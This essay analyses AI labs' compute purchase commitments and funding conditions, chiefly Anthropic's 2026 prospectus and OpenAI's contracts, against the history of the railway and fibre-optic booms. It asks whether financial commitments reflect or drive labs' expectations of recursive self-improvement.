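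Coffman and Odlyzko also suggested that data traffic might keep doubling every year, in a kind of Moore's law. That was too optimistic in the long run. *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic* (Odlyzko, 2017) describes a long decline in the growth rate. But they were right about the years when companies were building networks, the period an investor in 1998 needed to know about.

### Who repeated it, and who paid

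The 100-day figure spread well beyond people with something to sell. The US Department of Commerce repeated it in a 1998 report on the digital economy. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US telecoms regulator, wrote in a 2000 book that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. Late in 2000, James Crowe, head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the country's fibre supply could not possibly keep up. Crowe had earlier run the company that bought UUNET, so he was close to where the claim started.

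The claim may have begun as an honest confusion. In *off-topic* (2010), a mailing-list thread where network engineers looked back on the episode, Jessica Yu distinguished between predicting one network's growth from its own records and predicting the whole internet's growth without solid data. A company that is winning customers from its rivals can truthfully report growth much faster than the industry's. That might excuse a careless speech in 1997, but it doesn't explain why WorldCom was still making the claim in 2000, when its own staff could see the traffic on a large part of the backbone.

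Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-distance fibre networks in the United States at around $100 billion. Telecoms companies worldwide owed about $1 trillion by 2002, although some of that debt came from other mistakes, such as European firms overpaying for mobile phone licences. Meanwhile, engineers had learned to send many colours of light down a single fibre, so each fibre could carry far more than planned, and prices collapsed. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12 billion. WorldCom's bankruptcy that July, with debts of about $41 billion, was then the largest in American history. WorldCom had also committed an accounting fraud of around $11 billion, but companies with honest accounts failed too.

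Most of those who gained had sold early. Global Crossing's founder, Gary Winnick, sold more than $700 million of shares before the company failed. Investment banks earned fees for raising the money, while some of their analysts recommended the shares. Internet companies in the following decade got cheap capacity that other people had paid for.

Here too, the belief in a shortage came before most of the spending. It was correct at first, but it lasted four years after it stopped being true. Crowe had a network to fill and lenders to reassure, so he had a strong reason to keep believing in the shortage, or at least to keep announcing it. But the Commerce Department and Hundt believed in it as well, and they had no fibre to pay for. A number that many people repeated but few could check seems to have been enough to sustain the belief. Capital commitments may explain why the companies that could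 have checked the number didn't volunteer a correction.

### Starting from the technologies

Both booms are famous because they ended badly, and anyone who studies only famous failures will conclude that big forecasts are always wrong. Plenty of forecasts have been far too low. Odlyzko recounts that in the early 1980s the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T that the United States would have 800,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. The actual number was more than 100 million.

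Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, business scholars at the University of Maryland, tried to get around this problem in their 2019 book *Bubbles and Crashes*. They started with dozens of important technologies from roughly the past 150 years, then looked for the ones whose share prices had boomed and crashed. Many technologies, including very successful ones, never had a bubble. Goldfarb and Kirsch found that bubbles were more likely when it was deeply uncertain how anyone would make money from the technology, so that nobody could prove the optimists wrong. Bubbles were also more likely when inexperienced investors could easily buy shares, when some companies worked only on that technology, and when the technology made a good story.

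Most of these conditions fit railways and fibre. Inexperience fits less well, because Campbell and Turner found so little of it among the railway subscribers. Inexperienced people may have come in later by buying shares from the subscribers. Or the relevant inexperience may be with the technology, since a merchant in 1845 might have known the cotton trade well without knowing how a national railway network would behave.

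In 2025 Goldfarb told *Wired* magazine that AI met all four conditions and scored the maximum on their scale. That is a reason to expect trouble with share prices, but only weak evidence that the labs' forecasts are wrong, because investors can overpay for a technology even if it does everything its makers promised. Railways transformed Britain, and their revenue in 1905 was £109 million, far more than even the most optimistic people of the 1840s had hoped, but most of the original shareholders had died by then. The four conditions also leave out capital commitments, so the comparison can't show whether commitments make people more optimistic.

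### Where AI differs

AI labs' sales are growing rapidly. *Understanding the LLM Bubble*, in American Affairs, reports that in mid-2025 OpenAI was forecasting revenue of $100 billion in 2028. Its 2024 revenue was about $4 billion, so the forecast implied 25-fold growth in four years, faster than internet traffic grew after 1996. Revenue had to multiply by only about 2.2 each year to reach that level, and in 2025 it more than tripled. Investors can check the forecast against results every year, whereas railway shareholders had to wait until the lines opened.

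Sales can grow while returns fall, as happened with the railways. Campbell reports that the revenue of the ten largest railways rose by 44% between 1847 and 1850, but their mileage rose by 110%, so each mile earned less and dividends fell. For a lab, the equivalent of revenue per mile is revenue per dollar of compute. American Affairs calculates that OpenAI spent $2.25 in 2024 for every dollar of revenue. The essay also argues that language models can't really reason and so can't become much more useful. That claim was doubtful at the time and is now untenable, but the essay's question about whether customers will ever cover the cost doesn't depend on it.

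Chips also wear out or fall behind within a few years, while a railway embankment lasts for a century and fibre for decades. In 1846 Morrison predicted that railway profits would reach £28 million a year in 20 or 30 years, and they did after 29. A railway company could survive building that early because its embankments lasted. If a lab buys chips ten years before it needs them, they will be scrap by then, although the building and grid connection may still be useful. But because chips are short-lived, a lab has to decide every few years whether to buy more. If commitments do sustain belief, the effect should be strongest while a contract has years left to run, and a lab deciding whether to renew should find it easier to admit a mistake.

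Railway traffic takers and telecoms executives had to predict the behaviour of millions of people outside their companies, whereas a lab that forecasts recursive self-improvement (RSI) is predicting what its own product will do inside the lab. The lab should therefore know more about its subject than WorldCom knew about the whole internet. It can also make its forecast more likely to come true by using its chips for research, while a railway company could do very little to make people travel.

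The same feature makes the forecast harder for anyone else to check. In 1846 a railway shareholder could look up Porter's coach statistics, and in 1998 a WorldCom investor could read a traffic estimate by two people at a competitor. For recursive self-improvement, the closest equivalent from outside the labs is METR's heavily redacted review of Anthropic.

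## What labs owe for compute and what their funding depends on

Outsiders can now check much of what Anthropic owes, though they can't easily check a lab's forecasts of recursive self-improvement (RSI). On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. A prospectus is better evidence than a press release because the company is legally liable for false statements in it. OpenAI hasn't published one, so most of what is known about its contracts comes from announcements, leaks and its suppliers' filings.

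A lab's bills show how much it has to earn or raise, and when. The conditions on its funding show what would bring in more money. That could be RSI, a broader AI milestone, higher revenue, more chips in use, or a stock market listing.

### Adding up Anthropic's commitments

Within two days of the filing, commentators published totals for Anthropic's commitments ranging from $542 billion to about $800 billion. A week later, Anthropic gave its own total, which was higher than all of these. The totals differ mainly in what they include.

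The lowest total, $542 billion to $567 billion, comes from the Fortune article *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The article adds $417 billion of compute deals, which start in 2026 and 2027 and last between one and 20 years, to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for further capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. The total leaves out $125.2 billion of rent, before interest, that Anthropic will pay over five years for computing equipment in data centres that partners run for it.

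Another Fortune article, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), gives a total of up to $750 billion, including cloud contracts worth at least $475 billion. The total is almost exactly the sum of the cloud contracts, the $125.2 billion of rent and the upper estimate for later capacity. Two newsletters, *AI* (Parekh, 2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), give totals of roughly $800 billion. Parekh values the chip leases at about $161 billion, probably including interest, which would explain most of the difference from Kahn's total.

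Anthropic left its total blank in October and filled it in on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the figure as $895.4 billion of purchases and leases. Another amendment eight days later raised it to $900.9 billion. The total is higher than the outside counts partly because Anthropic signed more contracts after September. Long data centre leases may account for much of the rest of the difference. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces one 20-year lease to TeraWulf's filings.

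| Total | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | Compute deals and the capacity for 2028–31, but no chip leases |
| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | Cloud contracts, chip leases before interest, and the capacity for 2028–31 |
| About $800 billion | 28 October | Much the same, with a higher value for the leases |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's total for purchases and leases, without the capacity for 2028–31 |
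| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated |

Anthropic leaves the capacity for 2028 to 2031 out of its table of obligations because the cost depends on how much suppliers deliver and on what terms. With that capacity included, the November total would be between $1.03 trillion and $1.05 trillion.

### Which bills Anthropic can escape

Most of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments isn't due for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

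The contracts also differ in how firmly they bind Anthropic. The details in the table come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
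| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | The same, and it can cancel any capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay and total $276.2 billion. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It would still be bound by all three contracts if a model disappointed, demand fell or it decided to slow research.

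The SpaceX deal looks similar in size but is much easier to leave. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for chips in SpaceX's data centres, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). Later deals raised the payments to about $3.1 billion a month from December and added fixed periods that end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as those periods ended, it would stop paying by about the end of June, and its payments from December would total less than $22 billion, compared with the headline figure of $120.5 billion. SpaceX, which develops competing AI models, can also give notice, so Anthropic can't be sure of keeping the chips.

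Headline totals tend to hide this distinction. Kahn reports that Anthropic has pledged "at least" $389.9 billion to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, but that figure adds the first three companies' minimums as of October to the maximum Anthropic could pay SpaceX.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) sorts contracts by how easily the buyer can cancel. It lists $671.5 billion for Anthropic, with $441.7 billion marked non-cancelable and $218 billion partly cancelable. It marks no other company's contracts as non-cancelable, perhaps only because Anthropic had to disclose its terms and most other buyers didn't.

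Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to buy from it. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use and can cut back with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracted to buy about $10.8 billion of future services, less than one quarter's revenue. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it has to grow quickly to meet its commitments and that it expects its growth to slow.

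Long contracts make ordinary commercial sense because they are cheaper. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term deals, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Rijo reports that this spending was one of the main reasons Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous one. A lab that expected only steady sales growth might sign long contracts to avoid such a bill.

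### How long Anthropic's money would last

The economic models suggest that fixed bills encourage gambling mainly when a firm is close to being unable to pay them. Anthropic is not close to that point, with $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it raised another $81.3 billion by listing on the stock market, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

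A rough calculation shows how much room that gives it. The calculation assumes that research disappoints, customers stop increasing their spending, and nobody invests more money. It also assumes that revenue stays at $17.0 billion a quarter and that costs other than compute stay at about $5.7 billion, their third-quarter level excluding a $2.0 billion non-cash charge.

| October 2026 to December 2030 | Billions of dollars |
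|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments at the start | 131.9 |
| Money raised by the listing | 81.3 |
| Revenue | 288.3 |
| Costs other than compute | −96.3 |
| Compute commitments | −451.6 |
| Balance at the end | −46.4 |

Anthropic would run out of money, but probably not until 2030. Payments for the capacity it has left out of its table could bring that date forward to 2029. Leaving the SpaceX deal early could push the date back, if the $451.6 billion includes that deal in full. A fall in revenue would be worse, and a price war among labs could cause one. Even so, Anthropic could probably survive a couple of bad years without raising money, so it doesn't currently have to stake its survival on RSI to pay its bills.

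Anthropic could also sell more of its compute to customers if research stopped producing returns, though it might have to cut its prices to find enough buyers. Zinner's figures imply that compute cost Anthropic about $9 billion in the first half of 2026, and Kahn reports that serving customers cost only $2.4 billion, so most of the compute went to research. Kahn and Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, both put research compute at $9.7 billion, but that is more than Zinner's figure for all compute, so it probably includes other research costs.

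### Suppliers that also lend

Some of Anthropic's money for compute comes from companies that sell it compute. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in 2026 and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. To get the additional money, Anthropic has to meet conditions in some of its compute contracts and targets for its revenue over the previous 12 months. Anthropic says it has always exceeded the revenue targets. The $20 billion limit falls by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares alongside Anthropic's public offering.

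Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic shares and offered to invest another $15 billion in three equal instalments as compute capacity reaches agreed milestones. Cape Fear Advisors report that the offer expires 30 months after Anthropic lists, which would be in May 2029. The instalments give Anthropic a reason to keep its Amazon data centres on schedule even if it comes to doubt it needs them. That reason is fairly weak, because $15 billion is about 14% of the minimum Anthropic has to pay Amazon. Google's $20 billion is about 16% of the minimum Anthropic has to pay for Google's cloud.

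The largest offer comes from Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips. Forlini puts it at $42 billion, and Zinner explains that Anthropic can use it only for rent on equipment it leases from Broadcom. The offer therefore lets Anthropic postpone that rent.

Lenders outside the industry also finance labs' compute. In one deal, a company set up for the purpose borrowed about $35 billion, bought Google's chips, and leased them to Anthropic, whose rent will repay the debt. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of it, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Forkast puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt at $71 billion, which may include a similar $36 billion deal that was still preliminary. Because the guarantee shifts most of the risk to Broadcom, the lenders have less reason to restrain Anthropic from gambling, as lenders usually would. Broadcom has reason to urge caution because it could lose money, but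 it also profits when Anthropic orders more chips.

Suppliers' money may matter more as a signal than as cash. When Google and Amazon finance a customer, other investors may take it as evidence that the customer's plans are sound, although Google and Amazon also gain from selling to that customer. Membrane engineers similarly took each other's activity as evidence, but the suppliers' self-interest is easier to see.

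### OpenAI's plans and contracts

OpenAI's totals have changed much more than Anthropic's. In October 2025 Altman said the company had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, costing about $1.4 trillion over the following years. In the same broadcast, OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher.

By February 2026 OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. The earlier $1.4 trillion figure covered a longer period, so this wasn't necessarily a cut of more than half. In July the projection reportedly rose to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, found a figure of $856 billion in a presentation from the same month. These figures are all plans, which OpenAI can revise without breaking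 a contract.

OpenAI has signed contracts with a total face value of $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire. The largest is with Oracle, at about $300 billion, followed by Microsoft's at $250 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI* reports that a $38 billion contract with Amazon grew by $100 billion over eight years, which brings Amazon's share to $138 billion. Most of these contracts have no public exit terms. Some may be as strict as Anthropic's deal with Google, and others as loose as Anthropic's deal with SpaceX.

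| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Largest announced or reported total | $900.9 billion in signed purchases and leases | $1.4 trillion, as Altman described it in October 2025 |
| Contracts in AIStockWire's count | $671.5 billion | $730.4 billion |
| Share of that count marked non-cancelable | 66% | None, because most terms are undisclosed |
| Latest spending projection | $451.6 billion of existing commitments by the end of 2030 | $856 billion by 2030 |

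OpenAI's need for outside money is easier to estimate. *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in through 2030, even if its revenue grows about tenfold. *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a $110 billion funding round in February 2026, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. That would cover about 40% of the expected gap. OpenAI already had some cash and expected more investors to join, but it will probably still have to raise much more.

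Anthropic could pay its bills for several years if its revenue stayed flat, whereas OpenAI needs new investors even if its own forecasts come true. If the need to raise money makes labs more optimistic about RSI, or makes them talk about it more, the effect should be stronger at OpenAI. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's funding gap depends on spending it might be free to cut.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

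Until recently, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave both companies a financial stake in whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and much more later, in return for rights to use OpenAI's technology. Those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had built it. OpenAI could therefore have gained a great deal by declaring that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have had a strong reason to dispute the claim.

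OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A later agreement reportedly added a requirement that the technology be able to generate about $100 billion in profit for investors, which would have made AGI partly a business milestone. A very profitable assistant that did no AI research might have met this requirement, while a system that rapidly improved itself in secret might not have.

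Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Microsoft got rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would also stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft once the panel had verified AGI. OpenAI therefore still stood to gain from reaching AGI, but now only if the panel agreed that it had. In the same agreement, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

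In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement again. OpenAI now shares revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of how its technology progresses, so reaching AGI no longer reduces what it has to pay. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, but those rights are no longer exclusive.

This history fits poorly with the idea that capital commitments push labs towards grand AI milestones. OpenAI's most famous milestone clause was getting weaker while its commitments were growing fastest. One likely reason is that neither side wanted many billions of dollars in payments to depend on the meaning of "AGI". OpenAI would also have struggled to sell shares to the public while a panel could change its largest partnership at any time.

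### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's investment in OpenAI may include a newer milestone clause. Amazon promised $50 billion in February 2026 and agreed to pay $15 billion of it by the end of March. The other $35 billion is a separate tranche, meaning that Amazon pays it only on a set date or when a condition is met.

The Information, citing three people who had been in contact with OpenAI executives, reported during negotiations that this tranche might depend on whether OpenAI reached AGI or went public. The terms could still change at that point, but other outlets, including Tom's Hardware, repeated the report after the deal was announced.

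The filings on the signed deal confirm only half of it. According to GeekWire, Amazon can pay the $35 billion whenever it likes, but must pay if either of two events occurs. The first is a move by OpenAI to go public. Once OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, it can notify Amazon, which must then pay within four weeks, or within five business days of the public prospectus if that is later. The second is a "Mandatory Funding Event", a term whose definition is redacted in the filings, and it gives Amazon five business days to pay.

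That event could be AGI. The Information was right about the listing, which makes the rest of its report more believable. But the event could also be a revenue target, a number of working chips, or something that replaced AGI late in the negotiations.

Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." That would rule out a contract like Microsoft's old one, where rights ended at AGI, but not a contract that pays OpenAI when it reaches AGI. Many readers took the remark as a denial that such a contract exists, but neither the remark nor the blacked-out definition settles the matter.

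OpenAI may never need the secret trigger. Parekh expects the company to go public in 2027, well before Amazon's obligation expires on 31 December 2028. If it does, OpenAI can collect the money by filing the right documents, whatever its models can do by then. The obligation also ends if the companies' separate collaboration agreement ends, so OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with Amazon, whose chips it has agreed to use on a large scale.

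### Payments for deploying chips

Chipmakers have tried a simpler condition, investing as the customer installs their chips. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a nonbinding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI put each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems into use. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) describes how the plan became a $30 billion purchase of shares.

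AMD, a rival chipmaker, signed a similar deal with OpenAI in October 2025, but unlike Nvidia's, it was binding. It gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages that depend partly on how many AMD chips OpenAI deploys and partly on AMD's share price.

These deals give labs more reason to install chips but don't require them to use the chips for research. A lab that used all its chips to serve a chatbot would collect as much as one that used them to run automated experiments.

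### What the terms reward

The table sorts the known funding conditions by what a lab has to do to get the money. It leaves out the minimum payments labs owe cloud companies. Labs get no funding for making these payments, but they can use revenue from any source to make them.

| Condition | Largest amount | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Google's further financing for Anthropic | $20 billion | Revenue, and meeting conditions in compute contracts |
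| Amazon's further financing for Anthropic | $15 billion | Deployment |
| Broadcom's financing of Anthropic's rent | $42 billion | Deployment |
| AMD's shares for OpenAI | 160 million shares | Deployment, and a higher AMD share price |
| Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI (replaced) | $100 billion | Deployment |
| Amazon's tranche for OpenAI, listing trigger | $35 billion | A listing |
| Amazon's tranche for OpenAI, secret trigger | The same $35 billion | Unknown, possibly a broader AI milestone |
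| Microsoft's AGI clause (no longer affects payments) | OpenAI's revenue-share payments | A broader AI milestone |

None of these terms directly rewards RSI, or even an automated AI researcher, and most reward deployment. Anthropic's prospectus comes closest to setting a threshold for RSI in a passage on the company's safety policy, which says that AI may soon be dramatically speeding up its progress. Crossing that threshold brings no money, only extra safety rules.

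The contracts reward installing chips and selling access to them. As far as anyone can tell from the published terms, they don't pay labs to pursue recursive self-improvement. A lab that wanted to satisfy its suppliers as cheaply as possible would concentrate on products and automate its research only as far as that improved them. That could still be quite far, because a lab needs better models to keep its customers.

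Investors who hope for RSI have good reasons not to put it in a contract. Revenue, chips and listing dates are easy to count, whereas experts could honestly disagree about whether RSI had begun. Microsoft and OpenAI first needed a panel to settle a similar question, then stopped attaching payments to it. Shareholders also don't need an RSI clause, because their shares would rise if RSI made the lab much more valuable. The lack of RSI terms is therefore good evidence of what labs must do to collect the next instalment, but not of what their investors expect.

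The rewards for listing bear more on what labs advertise, and the timing allows a comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic collected its $81.3 billion in November 2026, while OpenAI has yet to list and may have $35 billion from Amazon depending on it. If the prospect of listing drives labs' public claims about RSI, OpenAI's should grow bolder relative to Anthropic's over the next year, though a large enough difference in their research results could also explain such a shift.

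## What the size of compute purchases says about belief

None of the known contracts pays a lab for recursive self-improvement (RSI), but a lab that expected RSI might sign them anyway. A firm's revealed belief is what its spending implies it expects, as distinct from what it says. If belief in RSI drives spending, labs that expect it soon should buy far more compute than their ordinary sales would justify. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained why his company hadn't done this.

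### Why Anthropic didn't order a trillion dollars a year

Amodei expects AI to become a "country of geniuses in a data center", with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners. He was about 90% sure that this would happen within ten years, and had a hunch that it would take one or two. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was at an annual rate of about $10 billion at the start of 2026.

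Anthropic has to reserve compute a year or two in advance. If its revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Anthropic could then afford $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. But Amodei said that if Anthropic ordered that much and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. The table shows the gap for this and the other cases he mentioned.

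| What happens to revenue | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Gap below a $1 trillion compute bill |
|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold in both years | $1 trillion | None |
| Falls slightly short | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Grows fivefold in both years | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Grows tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Investors can cover a gap for a while, but even the smallest of these is larger than the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic had raised in total by October.

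Ordering too much compute can put a lab out of business, which is worse than losing some sales by ordering too little. A careful lab therefore orders less than its best guess of what it will need. Anyone who inferred Amodei's forecast from Anthropic's orders alone would underestimate his optimism.

### Patel's challenge

Patel wasn't satisfied, and said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real country of geniuses. If banks and drug companies were slow to hire them, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on AI research. Patel thought Amodei's caution made more sense for someone who expected trillions of dollars in revenue to be about ten years away.

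Amodei rejected that date and said it was hard to imagine the trillions not arriving before 2030. But he allowed that they might come one to five years after the geniuses, because large companies need time for legal checks, security reviews and changes to old software. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between a capability existing, companies deploying it, and society changing as a result. When American factories adopted electricity, for example, productivity gains took two to four decades to show up across the sector. So someone can expect the geniuses very soon and still have good reason not to buy compute for customers who aren't ready.

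That doesn't answer Patel's point about research, because an automated AI researcher would work inside the lab and wouldn't need to wait for customers. On research, Amodei argued that returns diminish, with each doubling of compute yielding about the same improvement. By that reasoning, raising research spending from $50 billion to $70 billion achieves only about half as much as doubling it, and the extra $20 billion might do more good serving customers or paying engineers. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year would achieve much more than $300 billion, Patel replied that it would if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. Amodei granted that there was some gain, but not enough to justify the risk of bankruptcy.

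Amodei's reasoning fits a forecast of fast, fairly steady progress better than a forecast of imminent takeoff. If each improvement made the next one so much easier that progress kept accelerating, an early lead in compute would be worth far more than his rule suggests. In the interview, he also placed himself between people who think AI will spread very slowly and people who expect RSI to transform everything almost at once. Still, the bankruptcy argument would hold even for someone who expected a takeoff, because a lab that failed in 2027 would not benefit from a breakthrough in 2028.

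Amodei also pointed out that nobody could supply $10 trillion of compute by 2027. He estimated that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this was roughly tripling each year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He took this as a sign that the industry was buying what his forecast implied, even if no single company was. But most of that compute was an extrapolation, which doesn't show that anyone had ordered it.

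### Customers first, research with what is left

Amodei also described how a lab divides its compute. The lab first chooses the total, based on a guess about demand a year or two ahead. It has a target for the share used for research, but once the chips arrive, customers take what they need and research gets the rest.

In his example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion, the other half goes to research, and the lab makes a $50 billion profit. The table applies the same ratio, $3 of revenue for each dollar of compute that serves customers, to other levels of demand.

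| Revenue from customers | Compute serving customers | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $240 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion | $140 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $30 billion | $10 billion | $90 billion | −$70 billion |

Disappointing sales leave more chips for researchers. A lab that overestimated demand could therefore do more work towards RSI than it had planned, without anyone there becoming more confident that RSI was near. The boost might not last, because a lab with weak revenue would struggle to raise money and reserve compute for the following year. Amodei gives this as the reason labs don't put everything into research.

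The shortfall frees chips for research only if it comes from a lack of customers, because a price war would push chips out of research. Even then, a lab might rent its spare chips to another company, and its researchers would get nothing extra.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that labs publish audited figures for how they use their compute and shift it away from capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. If Amodei's model is right, a large enough surge in demand could reduce the compute left for research almost as much without any agreement to slow down, at least until the lab had spent the extra revenue on more chips.

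### What Anthropic's research compute shows

Anthropic's accounts only partly fit the model. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If $2.4 billion of that went to serving customers, as Kahn reports, up to about $6.5 billion, or 73%, was left for research.

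Research kept this large share even though demand was booming, partly because customers were much cheaper to serve than in Amodei's example. Each dollar of compute spent on them brought in almost $7 of revenue. But Anthropic also seems to have protected its research. Parekh said a shortage of compute was throttling the company's growth around the time of its first deal with SpaceX. If research got only the compute that customers didn't need, Anthropic would have moved chips from research to the waiting customers until the shortage ended.

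That choice is better evidence of belief than the total Anthropic spent, because the company gave up sales to make it. It's less clear what Anthropic believed in, since a lab also needs research compute to build its next ordinary product, and a model version loses almost all its value within a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) offers more specific evidence. It reports Anthropic's figures for one week, when about 12% of the company's research compute went to AI-driven research and development. If compute was still split as it had been in the first half of the year, that was less than a tenth of Anthropic's total. Anthropic might expect the share to rise quickly, but in July it was mostly using its research compute for work that AI didn't lead.

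The final training of Anthropic's models did not take up most of the $6.5 billion either. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. backslashN (2026) adds in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that this includes the later stages of training. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $140 million. Ten such runs would use little more than a fifth of the $6.5 billion.

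Kaplan also says that better algorithms, rather than more compute, have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities, yet calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if labs use most of their research compute to find better algorithms. Human researchers need chips for this work, and an automated AI researcher would too. We would therefore expect a large research budget both from a lab preparing for RSI and from one that only wanted to improve its models.

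### Orders and sales in 2026

By November, Anthropic had signed purchases and leases totaling $900.9 billion. It expects to incur $380.9 billion of this between October 2027 and the end of 2030, an average of about $117 billion a year, compared with the $1 trillion a year that Amodei had warned against ordering.

Revenue had grown even faster than the hopeful forecast. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter, which implies about $11.5 billion for the second. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion annualized. Mowshowitz called the quarter's growth disappointing at "only" 45%. If that growth continued, annualized revenue would reach almost $120 billion by the end of December, still ahead of the tenfold path.

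Belief in RSI isn't needed to explain orders of this size. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute cost Anthropic 58% of its revenue in the third quarter. To keep that share while paying $117 billion a year, Anthropic would need revenue of about $200 billion. Its sales growth could slow sharply, to just under 50% a year, and still reach that level. If it also paid in full for the capacity it has left out of its table of obligations, it would need growth of about 70% a year, which would still be a sharp slowdown.

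The sales forecast could still assume RSI. Anthropic can only keep growing if its models keep improving, and it may be counting on automated research to improve them. It will probably sign more contracts, so the current total is a minimum. But an investor who expected good coding tools and no RSI could have approved these orders.

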